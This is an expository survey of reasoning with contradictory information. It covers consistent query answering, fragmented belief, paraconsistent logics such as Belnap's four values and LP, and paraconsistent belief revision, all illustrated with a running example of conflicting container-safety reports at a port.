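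*Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) summarises when a question can be rewritten in this way. Jef Wijsen and Paraschos Koutris classified yes-or-no questions that ask whether matching rows exist and use each table at most once. Some of these questions have a rewriting. Others have none, but a different kind of program can still answer them quickly. The rest are coNP-complete, so a single repair can show that yes is not a consistent answer, but confirming a yes may take exponential time. Even some questions that involve only two tables are this hard.

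Those results assume a fixed question and a growing database. Hannula shows that if the question can grow too, the problem becomes Πp2-complete, a level above coNP, even when every question has a rewriting. The difficulty disappears if every key is a single column and a fixed number of the question's unknowns determine all the others through the keys. In the yard example, one unknown is enough, because in any repair the container determines the yard and the yard determines the guard. For longer chains, evaluating the rewritten question naively takes time exponential in the chain's length. Hannula describes a procedure that deletes unusable rows one table at a time and takes time proportional to the size of the database. With two-column keys, the general problem is hard again.

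A total or an average may differ from one repair to the next, so researchers report the range from the lowest value to the highest. *Computing Range Consistent Answers to Aggregation Queries via Rewriting* (2024) extends the rewriting approach to queries for these ranges.

Arbitrary logical sentences are harder to handle than tables with keys. To establish a bold consequence, a program has to find a suitable subset, then check that it is consistent and that it implies the conclusion. Each check can be hard. *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (2011) proves that bold inference is Σp2-complete in default logic, a related system for rules with exceptions.

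### Fragmented belief

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed that people's beliefs are similarly divided into fragments, each consistent, and that a person uses different fragments in different situations. In Johnston's version of an example from Lewis, a man called Andy believes while walking that Charing Cross Road runs east to west, and while on the train that it runs north to south. He acts sensibly on each belief and has never noticed the conflict. Seth Yalcin compares such a mind to an atlas whose maps need not agree.

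Unlike a maximal consistent subset, a fragment is selected according to the situation and can leave out beliefs that would cause no conflict. The main objection is therefore that a divided reasoner fails to combine what it knows. If only the yard office knows that the container was inspected and only the customs office knows the rule, neither concludes that the container is safe, although their beliefs are consistent. A port that used maximal consistent subsets would draw that conclusion, because a consistent store has only one such subset, the whole store.

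Defenders of fragmentation can answer that people do fail in this way. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a man who answers that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2h when asked who she is, but cannot say who lives in 2h. The example supports fragmentation as a description of human memory, but it gives no reason to design a reasoner that way.

Johnston accepts that beliefs form subsystems but denies that a rational person uses only one at a time. One of her examples of conflicting perspectives, from Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who has resolved to quit for the fourth time. Past failures are evidence that the smoker will fail again, but someone making a resolution also has reason to believe they will keep it. A smoker who considers only the evidence may stop trying, and one who ignores it may not take precautions such as avoiding friends who smoke.

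A fragmentationist could reply that the smoker switches quickly between two consistent fragments. But to make a single plan, the smoker has to carry conclusions from each fragment into the other. The theory then needs a rule for which conclusions can be carried over, because carrying over all of them would bring back the contradiction.

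## Paraconsistent logics: keeping both sides of a contradiction

Inference from consistent parts of a store avoids explosion by restricting which sentences the system may combine. A paraconsistent logic instead weakens the rules of inference, so the system may combine any of them. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed such a logic for a question-answering computer that takes data from several independent sources and has no strategy for giving up any of the data when the sources conflict. The computer answers strictly according to what it has been told.

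### Belnap's four values

The computer can mark each basic sentence "told true", "told false", both, or neither, which gives four possible values. The answers in the last column come from Strass's lecture.

| Value | Marks | Answer when someone asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (true) | told true | yes |
| F (false) | told false | no |
| B (both) | told true and told false | yes and no |
| N (neither) | none | don't know |

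A message can add a mark but never remove one. If the port has received only the message that the container is safe, q has the value T. The message ¬q changes the value to B, and no later message can change it again. The order of the messages does not affect the result, whereas it does with the operators for iterated revision.

J. Michael Dunn's rules for compound sentences work out the two marks separately:

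- ¬φ is told true if φ is told false, and told false if φ is told true.
- "φ and ψ" is told true if both halves are, and told false if at least one half is.
- "φ or ψ" is told true if at least one half is, and told false if both are.

These are the classical rules without the assumption that every sentence is exactly one of true or false. They give the following truth tables, with the values of φ on the left and those of ψ across the top.

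| φ | ¬φ | and T | and F | and B | and N | or T | or F | or B | or N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | F | T | F | B | N | T | T | T | T |
| F | T | F | F | F | F | T | F | B | N |
| B | B | B | F | B | F | T | B | B | T |
| N | N | N | F | F | N | T | N | T | N |

The least obvious entry is that "N and B" gives F. The conjunction is told false because the B half is told false, and it is not told true because the N half is not told true.

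A conclusion follows from some premises if every assignment of values that makes all the premises told true (T or B) also makes the conclusion told true. Logicians call this logic first-degree entailment, or FDE.

The explosion proof fails at its last step, disjunctive syllogism. Suppose q is B and z is F. Then ¬q and "q or z" are both B, so the addition step causes no problem. But disjunctive syllogism infers z, which is F, from "q or z" and ¬q. This inference fails because ¬q no longer rules out q, and "q or z" may be told true only because q is.

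The proof also fails earlier, on the third line, if p→q means "not p, or q". The modus ponens that produced q there is then a disjunctive syllogism, and it fails when p is B and q is F.

### The container example in LP

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP), published in 1979, drops the value N and keeps the rest of the tables. Logicians call a sentence with the value B a glut. Dropping B instead of N gives one of Stephen Kleene's logics, which allows for missing information but still explodes, because q and ¬q can never both be T.

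After the message, the port's store is {p, p→q, r, ¬q}. Since p and ¬q must be at least true, p is T or B, and q is F or B. If p is T and q is F, the rule "not p, or q" is F, so only the other three combinations are possible.

| p | q | Where the conflict lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | B | The container is both safe and not safe. |
| B | F | The container was both inspected and not inspected. |
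| B | B | both |

At least one of p and q is therefore a glut, but the premises do not determine which. p, ¬q and r follow from the store because they are in it. The sentence q does not follow, because it is F in the second row. An unrelated sentence z does not follow either, because nothing prevents it from being F. FDE gives the same results, because the premises give each of p, q and r at least one mark.

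The port no longer believes q, even though nobody deleted a sentence. If the clerk had also entered q on a line of its own, q would be B in every remaining assignment, so it would follow. As with belief bases, it matters whether the port holds a belief independently or derives it from others.

The rule is also a glut in all three rows. Since p and ¬q both follow, "the container was inspected and is not safe" also follows, and this is the negation of the rule. The port therefore believes both the rule and a counterexample to it. A port that uses cautious inference never does this, because all its beliefs follow from a single consistent subset.

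### The price, and how to reduce it

LP draws fewer conclusions than classical logic even from consistent information, as Qiao and Roos (2014) point out in *An argumentation system for reasoning with conflict-minimal paraconsistent ALC*. The port's store was consistent before the message arrived, but q still did not follow from p and p→q in LP, because p might have been a glut. A port that switched from classical logic to LP would therefore lose q even before anyone had disputed it.

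The loss also affects subjects unrelated to the contradiction. Suppose the port adds the rule r→s, "if the container arrived on Tuesday, storage fees start on Friday". Nobody has questioned the arrival date, but s does not follow in LP, because the premises are still at least true when r is B and s is F.

Priest's remedy, minimally inconsistent LP, treats sentences as consistent unless the premises force a glut. *Sequent-Type Calculi for Systems of Nonmonotonic Paraconsistent Logics* (2020) defines it using the LP assignments that make the premises at least true. An assignment is discarded if the set of basic sentences it treats as gluts has a proper subset that is the full set of gluts for another of these assignments. A conclusion follows if it is at least true in every remaining assignment.

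At the port, the survivors have either p or q as their only glut. An assignment in which r is also a glut has a longer list of gluts, so the port discards it. That leaves r with the value T, so s follows. The sentence q still does not follow, because in some of the survivors p is a glut and q is F. Under this logic, q therefore follows until the message ¬q arrives, and then no longer follows. If the premises are consistent, the survivors contain no gluts, so the port draws exactly the classical conclusions.

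Storing q separately makes it a glut in every assignment, so the survivors now have q as their only glut, and p is simply T. The port can therefore still use p in other inferences, such as from "if the container was inspected, its seal number is on file" to the seal number being on file. If q is only derived, p may be the glut instead, and the port loses that conclusion.

The price of the remedy is monotony. If somebody denies that the container arrived on Tuesday, r becomes a glut and s disappears.

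Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, model the same idea as a process. A reasoner applies disjunctive syllogism provisionally and records which sentences it assumed to be consistent. If a contradiction involving one of those sentences turns up later, the reasoner withdraws the conclusion. This can happen without any new message, because the reasoner may take a while to discover a contradiction among the premises it already has.

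Another repair is to stop reading "if p then q" as "not p, or q". According to *Interpolation in Non-Classical Logics* (2025), LP's own conditional satisfies neither modus ponens nor modus tollens (the inference from "if p then q" and ¬q to ¬p). Middelburg's *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (2011) describes a version of LP with an extra conditional, φ⊃ψ, which is T if φ is F and otherwise has the same value as ψ. If the port's rule is p⊃q, then q follows from p whether or not p is a glut. With ¬q also in the store, q must be B, so the answer to whether the container is safe is "yes and no".

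The new conditional restores modus ponens but not modus tollens, so the port has no reason to doubt the inspection record, and the contradiction is confined to q. Trusting the record would be a mistake if the inspection never took place. The unrelated sentence z still does not follow, because disjunctive syllogism remains invalid. Middelburg reports that any propositional logic whose consequence relation properly extends this one is no longer paraconsistent.

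### Declaring a sentence consistent

Minimally inconsistent LP assumes consistency by default. Logics of formal inconsistency, which grew out of Newton da Costa's work in Brazil, instead add an operator ∘ so that the reasoner can state that a sentence φ is consistent, written ∘φ. In these logics, φ and ¬φ alone do not imply every sentence, but φ, ¬φ and ∘φ together do.

The three combinations in the table above show what such a declaration does if the port adds ∘ to LP:

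- ∘p rules out the two rows where p is a glut. In the remaining row q is B, so q follows again, alongside ¬q.
- ∘q rules out the two rows where q is a glut. In the remaining row p is B, so ¬p follows, alongside p.
- ∘p and ∘q together rule out every row, so every sentence follows and explosion is back.
- ∘r leaves the dispute over the container alone and restores the inference from r and r→s to s.

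The consistency operator ∘ can be defined from other connectives. Middelburg defines it as "φ⊃⊥ or ¬φ⊃⊥", where ⊃ is the conditional and ⊥ is a sentence that is always F. This formula is T when φ is T or F, because one half is then T, and F when φ is B, because both halves are then F. In da Costa's system C₁, ∘φ abbreviates ¬(φ and ¬φ).

These declarations give the port finer control than a default, because it can use classical logic on arrival dates and a weaker logic on inspections. But someone has to decide which sentences to declare consistent, and a wrong decision can do more harm than an ordinary false belief. If the port declares safety reports consistent and two of them conflict, it can prove any conclusion, including that the harbour master is a spy.

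### What "both" could mean

Someone can use a logic that allows a sentence to be both true and false without believing that true contradictions exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paraconsistent logic distinguishes paraconsistency, a property of a consequence relation, from dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Belnap called his four values "unabashedly epistemic", because they record what the computer has been told, and Dunn explicitly denied claiming that any sentence is in fact both true and false.

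Priest does hold that some contradictions are true. His best-known candidate is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". If it is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. Priest accepts that it is both. A true contradiction is not plausible in the case of the container, where conflicting reports are a reason to suspect a mistake, a lie or a misunderstanding.

David Lewis explored the last of these possibilities in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), where he suggested reading "both true and false" as "true on one way of resolving an ambiguity and false on another". Suppose q is "the container is safe", which could mean that it is safe to lift or that it is safe to store next to food, and only the first is true. Then q and ¬q are each true on some reading. "q or z" is also true on the first reading, even if z is false on every reading. Disjunctive syllogism, which infers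 z from "q or z" and ¬q, fails here because it commits the fallacy of equivocation, reading q one way in the first premise and the other way in the second.

Lewis showed that LP contains exactly the inferences that preserve the property of being true on some reading, provided a word may have different readings within one sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank". The usual advice is to remove every ambiguity before reasoning, but Lewis imagined a pessimist objecting that ambiguity is everywhere, so nobody can finish. He replied that it is enough to continue until each sentence is either true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them, though he had no firm view on whether that is always possible.

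He rejected true contradictions outright, but admitted that he could not defend this against Priest by the normal rules of debate, because Priest's challenge left him no undisputed premises to argue from. He also rejected Belnap's logic as an account of inconsistent information. He agreed that q and ¬q may both be true according to a store of information, but not that their conjunction is, because on his fragmentation view the two sentences usually belong to different fragments. On that view, φ and ψ can both hold while "φ and ψ" fails, so Belnap's table for "and" is wrong.

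This is a serious objection if the table is meant to describe how people handle conflicting beliefs. It is weaker against a proposal for building a computer, since a designer can choose how "and" works. But with LP's "and", the port combines the inspector's report with the caller's and concludes that the container was inspected and is not safe, which neither of them claimed.

Whether contradictions can be true also affects what minimally inconsistent LP guarantees. *On Priest on Nonmonotonic and Inductive Logic* (Restall, 2016) considers the criticism that this logic can lead from truths to falsehoods. Priest had replied that no logic in which new premises can cancel conclusions should be expected to preserve truth. Restall shows that this reply is mistaken. If every possible world is consistent and complete, any premises that are true together in a world have an assignment without gluts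 that matches that world. The logic keeps this assignment when it selects the least inconsistent ones, so every conclusion that follows must also be true in that world. The port can therefore rely on the logic whenever everything in its store is true. Priest cannot use this argument, because he believes that the actual world contains contradictions.

### What the four values leave out

Belnap's tables calculate the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts, but a source may supply only the compound. Marcello D'Agostino, Costanza Larese and Alejandro Solares-Rojas, in a chapter of *Logical Reasoning in Social Settings* (Piazza, Tesi and Vigiani, 2025), give the example of a computer that reports that either the username or the password is wrong. The user is told that the disjunction is true, but not that either half is. Similarly, somebody entered the port's rule, "not p, or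 q", as a general policy without reporting on this container.

They also point out that T, F and N depend on what sources have not said. The value T means that some source has affirmed the sentence and no source has denied it, which the port can be sure of only if it has heard from everyone. Later messages can change every value except B. Their logic therefore works with partial values such as "at least true" and uses only inferences that need no temporary assumptions. It proves less than FDE, but a program can work out its conclusions efficiently. For FDE and LP, as for classical logic, deciding what follows is coNP-complete, so tolerating contradictions does not make reasoning any easier in the worst case.

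Other work adds values to Belnap's four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* considers a computer that receives reports from other computers that use Belnap's scheme. If one reports that q is T and another that q is B, the combination is not one of the original four values. Representing every combination of the four requires 2⁴, or sixteen, values. In *How a computer might think*, Basu (2026) adds a fifth value for sentences whose truth cannot be known and develops two logics for it.

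None of these schemes measures how much evidence there is on each side. The value of q is B whether one anonymous denial contradicts a hundred inspections or the evidence is evenly split. Annotated logics, which V. S. Subrahmanian proposed in 1987, attach a value to each basic sentence to show what the reasoner believes about it. In one version, the value is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 that measure the evidence for and against the sentence. Belnap's T, F, B and N are the extreme cases (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Engineers have used annotated logics in robotics and medical diagnosis.

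Negation swaps the two numbers. Conjunction takes the smaller of the numbers in favour and the larger of the numbers against, and disjunction does the reverse. If "the valve is sound" has the value (0.9, 0.4) and "the seal is sound" has (0.6, 0.1), then "both are sound" has (0.6, 0.4). A claim's two numbers need not add up to 1, because they are not the probabilities of the claim and its negation.

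Ben Goertzel's *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) connects the four values to probability. Goertzel averages them over many situations to obtain the two numbers that an AI framework called Probabilistic Logic Networks attaches to a sentence. With n⁺ pieces of evidence for it, n⁻ against it and a constant k, these are:

strength = n⁺ / (n⁺ + n⁻)

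confidence = (n⁺ + n⁻) / (n⁺ + n⁻ + k)

If k is 10, one report on each side gives a strength of 0.5 and a confidence of about 0.17. A hundred reports on each side give the same strength but a confidence of about 0.95. A port that stored only the probability 0.5 could not distinguish the two cases. Even the two numbers together don't show whether the reports contradict each other. A coin that lands heads in 100 of 200 tosses gets the same values as a container on which 200 inspectors are evenly split, although the coin reports can all be correct and half of the inspectors must be mistaken.

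### Acting on "yes and no"

Critics can fairly object that beliefs are supposed to guide action and that the value B does not. For example, a foreman who asks whether the container is safe to load and is told "yes and no" still has to decide what to do.

A logic only determines what follows from the port's information. Choosing between two reports requires further information, such as how reliable the sources are. The port can also set a policy for each value. For instance, it might load a container only if q is T, and hold it otherwise. How strict the policy should be depends on how the harm of loading a dangerous container compares with the harm of delaying a safe one.

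The value B is also more useful than N, even if the port holds the container in both cases. Any competent inspector can help if q is N, but if q is B, the port needs someone to find out why two reports disagree, and it knows which reports to start with.

The objection is harder to answer once the port has inspected the container. Suppose an inspector opens it, finds it safe and reports q. The port has already marked q "told true", so the report changes nothing, and under the policy the container stays where it is. Rewording the report doesn't help in plain LP, because if every basic sentence is B, then so is every compound sentence, and so no sentence can rule out that q is a glut. In a logic of formal inconsistency, the inspector could report "q, and ∘q", but this would cause an explosion because the old message ¬q is still in the store. With graded evidence, the inspection would shift the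 balance, though perhaps not by much if many people had repeated the false report. For the inspection to settle the matter, the port has to be able to remove ¬q.

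## Revising beliefs under a paraconsistent logic

A port that uses a paraconsistent logic can store conflicting messages without explosion. Graham Priest asked why a reasoner that allows inconsistent beliefs should ever reject a belief, when it could add each new one to the rest. *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change* (Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro, 2017) quotes a reply from Patrick Girard and Koji Tanaka, who hold that accepting a contradiction is different from resolving one, and that resolving one still requires revision.

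The port needs more than addition, which cannot remove beliefs. An inspection can settle the dispute about safety only if the port can drop ¬q, which requires revision. The port also needs contraction, because if a caller admits to making up a report, the port should withdraw it without adopting the opposite.

AGM revision has the opposite fault, since it resolves contradictions unrelated to the message. *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2022) gives an example that fits the port. Suppose the port has conflicting records of the inspection, so it believes both p and ¬p, and has separately recorded that the container is safe (q) and arrived on Tuesday (r). It then learns ¬q. AGM requires the result to be consistent, so the port would also have to give up at least one of p and ¬p, although it has learned nothing new about the inspection. Schwind and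 colleagues want the port to end up with p, ¬p, ¬q and r.

### How the postulates collapse in LP

Schwind and colleagues start from a version of AGM by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, which represents the reasoner's beliefs as a single sentence κ. Vacuity requires that if κ and the message φ are consistent, then κ*φ is "κ and φ". But in LP, the assignment that makes every basic sentence a glut is a model of every set of sentences. No message ever counts as inconsistent with the beliefs, so Vacuity turns every revision into simple addition, and the Consistency postulate becomes trivially true.

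A much weaker postulate leads to the same result. Suppose Vacuity required only that revising by a logical truth change nothing. The two supplementary postulates, whose consistency condition LP always meets, together say that

κ*(φ and ψ) is equivalent to "(κ*φ) and ψ".

If φ is a logical truth, the left side is κ*ψ and the right side is "κ and ψ". Revision is addition again.

Whether revision collapses into addition depends partly on how the Vacuity postulate is worded. The original postulate applies when the beliefs do not contain ¬φ. In classical logic, this is equivalent to φ being consistent with the beliefs. The equivalence fails in LP, because a port that believes ¬q still has a model in common with q. Testa and colleagues keep the original wording, and in their systems revision can differ from addition.

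### Expansion with the most classical worlds

Schwind and colleagues keep the test of consistency but change what it means to add a message. An LP world assigns T, F or B to each basic sentence. The sentence "p and q" is at least true in four worlds: TT, TB, BT and BB, with p's value first. The last three satisfy it only because B, a glut, counts as true. A representative world of κ satisfies κ but would no longer do so if any of its gluts became plain T or F. The only representative world of "p and q" is TT.

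The new expansion, κ+φ, keeps the representative worlds of κ in which φ is at least true. If there are no such worlds, the expansion is inconclusive, and by convention it makes every basic sentence a glut. The new postulates use this expansion where the original postulates used "and".

| Postulate | Formal statement | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LP1 | κ*φ implies φ | The reasoner believes the message, perhaps as a glut. |
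| LP2 | If κ+φ is conclusive, κ*φ is equivalent to κ+φ | If some representative world fits the message, the reasoner keeps exactly those that do. |
| LP4 | If κ and κ′ are equivalent in LP, and so are φ and φ′, then κ*φ is equivalent to κ′*φ′ | Only wording that makes a difference in LP matters. |
| LP5 | (κ*φ)+ψ implies κ*(φ and ψ) | This adapts one supplementary postulate. |
| LP6 | If (κ*φ)+ψ is conclusive, κ*(φ and ψ) implies (κ*φ)+ψ | This adapts the other. |

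The representation theorem resembles Grove's result about spheres. An operator satisfies these five postulates if and only if it ranks all LP worlds by plausibility, with the representative worlds of κ together at the top, and responds to φ by choosing the most plausible worlds in which φ is at least true. In the port example, the operator now ranks 27 worlds instead of eight.

In the container example without r, the paper compares two sets of beliefs that are equivalent in classical logic but not in LP.

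| Stored beliefs | Representative worlds (p, then q) | A result of revising by ¬q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p and q | TT | TF |
| p and p→q | TT and BF | BF |

In the first row, the port decides that the container was inspected and is not safe. In the second, it believes that the container was both inspected and not inspected, although both the beliefs and the message were consistent. Schwind and colleagues present the second result as a sensible possibility, but LP2 requires it, because BF is a representative world that fits the message.

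This is hard to defend in the port example. Nobody has denied that the inspection took place, and a port with good reason to blame the rule could not blame it. The problem arises because LP2 treats TT and BF as equally good descriptions of the old beliefs. Minimally inconsistent LP would have discarded BF, since TT has no gluts.

The port can avoid the problem by listing the classical worlds that fit its beliefs and storing that list, which here amounts to "p and q". Schwind and colleagues prove that, after this step, every classical operator has a counterpart among theirs that gives the same results whenever the old beliefs are consistent. These operators also satisfy the postulate LP3, which requires certain basic sentences to stay free of gluts after the revision if they are free of gluts in every representative world of the beliefs and of the message.

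### Setting a price on gluts

Schwind and colleagues also extend Dalal's operator, which counts how many basic sentences change value. Switching a value between T and F still counts as 1. Changing T or F to a glut counts as c, a number the designer chooses. In one of their examples, a reasoner rejects twelve basic sentences and receives a message that leaves four main options.

| Option | Values reversed | New gluts | Cost |
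| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5c |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4c |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2c |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

If c is 1, the first three options tie for the lowest total, 5. If c is 2, the last two tie at 7, and if c is above 2, only the fourth option, which has no gluts, has the lowest total. If c is below 1, the reasoner never reverses a value when it could make that value a glut instead, so it picks option 1 and variants of options 2 and 3 with gluts in place of the reversals.

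If the port has stored p, q and r separately, the message ¬q makes q a glut (both true and false) when c is below 1. When c is not below 1, q becomes false and the port keeps p and r.

### Contraction and spheres in other logics

Greg Restall and John Slaney had earlier studied belief change in FDE. According to Testa and colleagues, Restall and Slaney's contraction does not satisfy Recovery, the postulate that putting a belief back restores everything lost with it. Tanaka (2005), in *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change*, instead describes their sphere system as satisfying all the AGM postulates. Recovery might be expected to fail because FDE rejects disjunctive syllogism. A classical reasoner that gives up φ can keep "not φ, or ψ" and use disjunctive syllogism to regain ψ when φ returns. Rejecting this step also removes the awkward result about Cleopatra's son.

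Tanaka's paper rebuilds Grove's spheres on three families of paraconsistent logic. The usual definition of contraction no longer works because it adds worlds where ¬φ is true, and φ may also be true in those worlds, so Tanaka instead adds worlds where φ is not true. Da Costa's family has two rows in the table because its members behave differently.

| Logic | Is revision just addition? | Recovery | Supplementary revision postulates |
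| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant logic B | yes | open | both hold |
| Da Costa's Cω | yes | open | both hold |
| Da Costa's C₁, C₂ and so on | yes, unless the beliefs rule out that the message is a glut | holds | both hold |
| Jaśkowski's discussive logic | no | open | Superexpansion fails, Subexpansion is open |

Success, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality hold in every row. Tanaka's form of Consistency, which requires the revised beliefs to contain every sentence exactly when the message is contradictory, fails in every row. This failure is welcome because a revision method that tolerates contradictions should not add every sentence to the beliefs when it receives a contradiction.

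In the relevant logic, every sphere includes a world where all sentences are true. The innermost sphere therefore always contains a world that fits the message, so the port never has to look further out, and revision reduces to addition. Discussive logic avoids this by modelling a conversation in which each participant is consistent and accepting whatever at least one of them holds. Superexpansion fails in this logic because a port can receive "safe" and then "not safe" without coming to believe everything, but the single message "safe and not safe", which no consistent participant could hold, makes it believe everything.

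Tanaka concludes that AGM needs only a small repair, dropping Consistency. That is true of the list of postulates, but in three of the four rows the remaining postulates mostly describe addition. Testa and colleagues reply that this collapse of revision into addition comes from Tanaka's construction, for which nobody has proved a representation theorem.

### Two negations and a consistency operator

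Testa and colleagues build revision from contraction. Their first system, AGMp, covers any paraconsistent logic that adds a second, weaker negation ¬ to classical logic and in which "φ or ¬φ" is always true. One such logic is the version of LP with the extra conditional ⊃, where the strong negation ∼φ is "φ⊃⊥". The sentences φ and ∼φ together imply everything, but φ and ¬φ do not.

With two negations there are two Levi identities:

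- K*φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ removes the weak denial of the message, so the reasoner ends up on the side of the message.
- K*φ = (K÷∼φ)+φ removes only the strong denial. This is enough to prevent explosion, and the reasoner may go on believing ¬φ.

Suppose the port believes ¬q and an inspector reports q. Under the first identity, the port drops ¬q. Under the second identity, it has nothing to remove, because ¬q does not imply ∼q, so it believes both q and ¬q.

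The first identity also gives the result that Schwind and colleagues wanted for the disputed inspection, although they write that no existing operator does so. To accept ¬q, the port must remove q, but it can keep p, ¬p and r. Schwind and colleagues point out that their own theory has the advantage of a representation theorem that covers the supplementary postulates, whereas Testa and colleagues treat only the basic ones.

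The Inclusion postulate is also more restrictive in AGMp than in AGM. It allows the port to believe only what its old beliefs and the message jointly imply. When these conflict, they imply every sentence in AGM, so the postulate excludes nothing. In AGMp, if the port stores its rule as p⊃q and learns ¬q, it may give up the inspection record, but it can't conclude that the inspection never took place, because ¬p does not follow from p, p⊃q, r and ¬q.

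In these logics, two sentences can be equivalent while their weak negations are not. Testa and colleagues therefore restrict extensionality, requiring the same response to equivalent sentences only if their weak negations are equivalent too. Recovery holds again, because in these logics it is equivalent to a postulate that the system keeps.

Their second system, AGM°, uses the operator ∘ from the logics of formal inconsistency. In this system, declaring a sentence consistent also protects it from removal, so if the port believes ∘q, contraction by q changes nothing. Testa and colleagues suggest that a programmer might use this to protect database entries, and that it might also protect unrepealable norms in a legal code.

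Because the system keeps Success, this protection fails when the system receives the negation of a protected belief. Suppose the port believes q and ∘q and receives ¬q. It cannot remove q and must add ¬q, so it now believes q, ¬q and ∘q, from which every sentence follows. Screened revision would have ignored the message. If the port uses LP with ⊃, it cannot avoid this result by first contracting by ∘q, because ∘∘q is a logical truth in that logic and so protects ∘q as well.

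### The argument from information economy

*The Cost of Consistency* (Testa, 2015) argues that AGM's aim of keeping beliefs consistent conflicts with its aim of losing as little information as possible. A port with a classical belief set has to remove q before it adds ¬q, so it loses information before it has considered the two claims together.

A port that reasons paraconsistently can use external revision, which adds the message first. While the port holds both claims, it can still draw conclusions from each, and it has learned that q is in dispute. It can then remove whatever it values least, since only the final result has to be consistent. Semi-revision, which Testa and colleagues extend from belief bases to belief sets, also lets the port drop the message instead of the old belief. Testa concludes that even someone who shares AGM's aims should reason paraconsistently while revising.

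If only the final beliefs are compared, however, external revision saves less than it appears to. In the logics that AGMp covers, internal and external revision can reach the same results from a given belief set. If ψ follows from K and the message φ together, then K already contains the conditional from φ to ψ. Internal revision can keep that conditional and regain ψ when it adds φ, so adding φ first gives the port nothing extra to save. The two methods differ in how their choices must fit together across belief sets, because external revision must give the same result for K and K+φ when φ arrives.

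The argument therefore supports holding both claims temporarily, and the benefit depends on what the port does in the meantime. Under this argument, removing a false belief also counts as a loss. A port that keeps both q and ¬q keeps more sentences than one that settles on ¬q, but if the container is leaking, the extra sentence, q, is false.

### Errors that the reasoner never has to correct

If nothing forces the port to choose, it may keep that error indefinitely. A policy of only adding beliefs has this fault by design. So does Schwind and colleagues' operator when c is below 1, because the revised beliefs then always imply all the old ones. They prove that no other value of c has this effect, and they call the property acceptable, though not necessary.

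Their other operators have the same problem. Suppose q, "the container is safe", is already a glut, and an inspector reports q. In every representative world q is at least true, so expanding by q changes nothing, and LP2 requires that revising by q change nothing either. The same holds for ¬q, whatever the penalty for a glut. Schwind and colleagues recommend tolerating an inconsistency only until explicit information resolves it, but under their postulates a plain report that the container is safe cannot resolve this one, and neither can a plain report that it is not.

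AGMp handles this case better. With the first Levi identity, revising by q removes ¬q even if the port already believes q, so the inspection settles the dispute. External revision has the same effect, and semi-revision removes at least one side. The objection therefore does not apply to Testa's proposal as it stands. But these operators resolve the conflict as soon as the message arrives, which leaves no time to investigate.

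A defender of tolerance can add that AGM keeps errors too. If an AGM port wrongly accepts ¬q, its beliefs are consistent and give it no sign of the error, while a port that holds both q and ¬q has a sign that one of its sources was wrong. This reply is fair as long as someone acts on the sign. Otherwise, the contradiction leads to conflicting conclusions about other subjects. If the port's rules send safe containers to Thursday's ship and unsafe ones to quarantine, a port that can use modus ponens concludes that this container should go to both.

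None of these theories determines when to stop tolerating a contradiction. A selection function determines which beliefs to remove only after the port has decided to remove some. Consolidation can remove every contradiction from a belief set that has not already exploded, but its postulates don't specify when to use it. The value of c is the same for a mistyped departure time as for a dangerous cargo, and it doesn't rise while a dispute remains open.

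Two other approaches come closer. Edwin Mares gives the reasoner one list of sentences it believes and another of sentences it rejects, and requires only that no sentence be on both. The port could then believe q and ¬q until it had grounds to reject one of them. Priest ranks candidate sets of beliefs by several criteria, including consistency, explanatory power and how little they rely on ad hoc assumptions. The port would then resolve a contradiction when a consistent alternative scored better overall. Someone still has to weigh the criteria against each other, and ranking today's candidates does not determine whether the port should choose now or open the container first.

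## Seeking further evidence before choosing a side

A port that responds to the contradiction by suspending judgement and opening the container is using an evidence-seeking strategy. In terms of the Levi identity, it stops halfway through a revision, having given up q ("the container is safe") but not yet added the message ¬q. This violates the Success postulate during the inquiry, because the port has received ¬q but does not believe it.

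### The procedure

At the port, the strategy has five steps:

1. Detect the conflict. The port derives q from the inspection record (p) and the rule (p→q), and finds that it has also received ¬q.
2. Stop relying on q, on ¬q, and on anything derived from either. If the port used q to book a place on Thursday's ship, it puts the booking on hold. It must also stop combining p with p→q, because together they would give it q again.
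3. Choose a question, such as "is the container leaking?" or "did anyone inspect it?"
4. Gather an answer, by sending somebody to look or by asking a source that had no part in the dispute.
5. Decide. The port gives up whatever the answer counts against and takes back the rest, including the booking if the reasons for it still hold.

The second step does not specify how much judgement to suspend. If the port suspends judgement only on which of the message, the rule and the record is wrong, it keeps the same beliefs as under cautious inference. One of these is "if the container is safe, it was inspected", which the port should also drop if it suspects that more than one of the three sentences is wrong. Unlike a port that reasons cautiously, which can remain in this state indefinitely, an evidence-seeking port has committed itself to finding out more.

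### Levi on falling into inconsistency

Isaac Levi gave the main philosophical account of this strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his work in the 1970s with posing many of the problems that belief revision theorists have studied since. He built on the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce's view of belief and doubt. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) explains that, on this view, people see no serious possibility that what they fully believe is false, so they see no point in investigating it. Levi's example is the American government before the invasion of Iraq. Officials who were certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction had no reason, from their own point of view, to let the weapons inspectors continue.

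A reasoner needs a positive reason to start doubting, and a contradiction can supply one. Levi thought reasoners get into contradictions through what he called routine expansion. A reasoner decides in advance to trust a source, such as its own eyes or a reliable witness, and then believes whatever the source reports without deliberating each time. Such a source can correct beliefs the reasoner would never have thought to question, but its reports can also make the reasoner's beliefs inconsistent.

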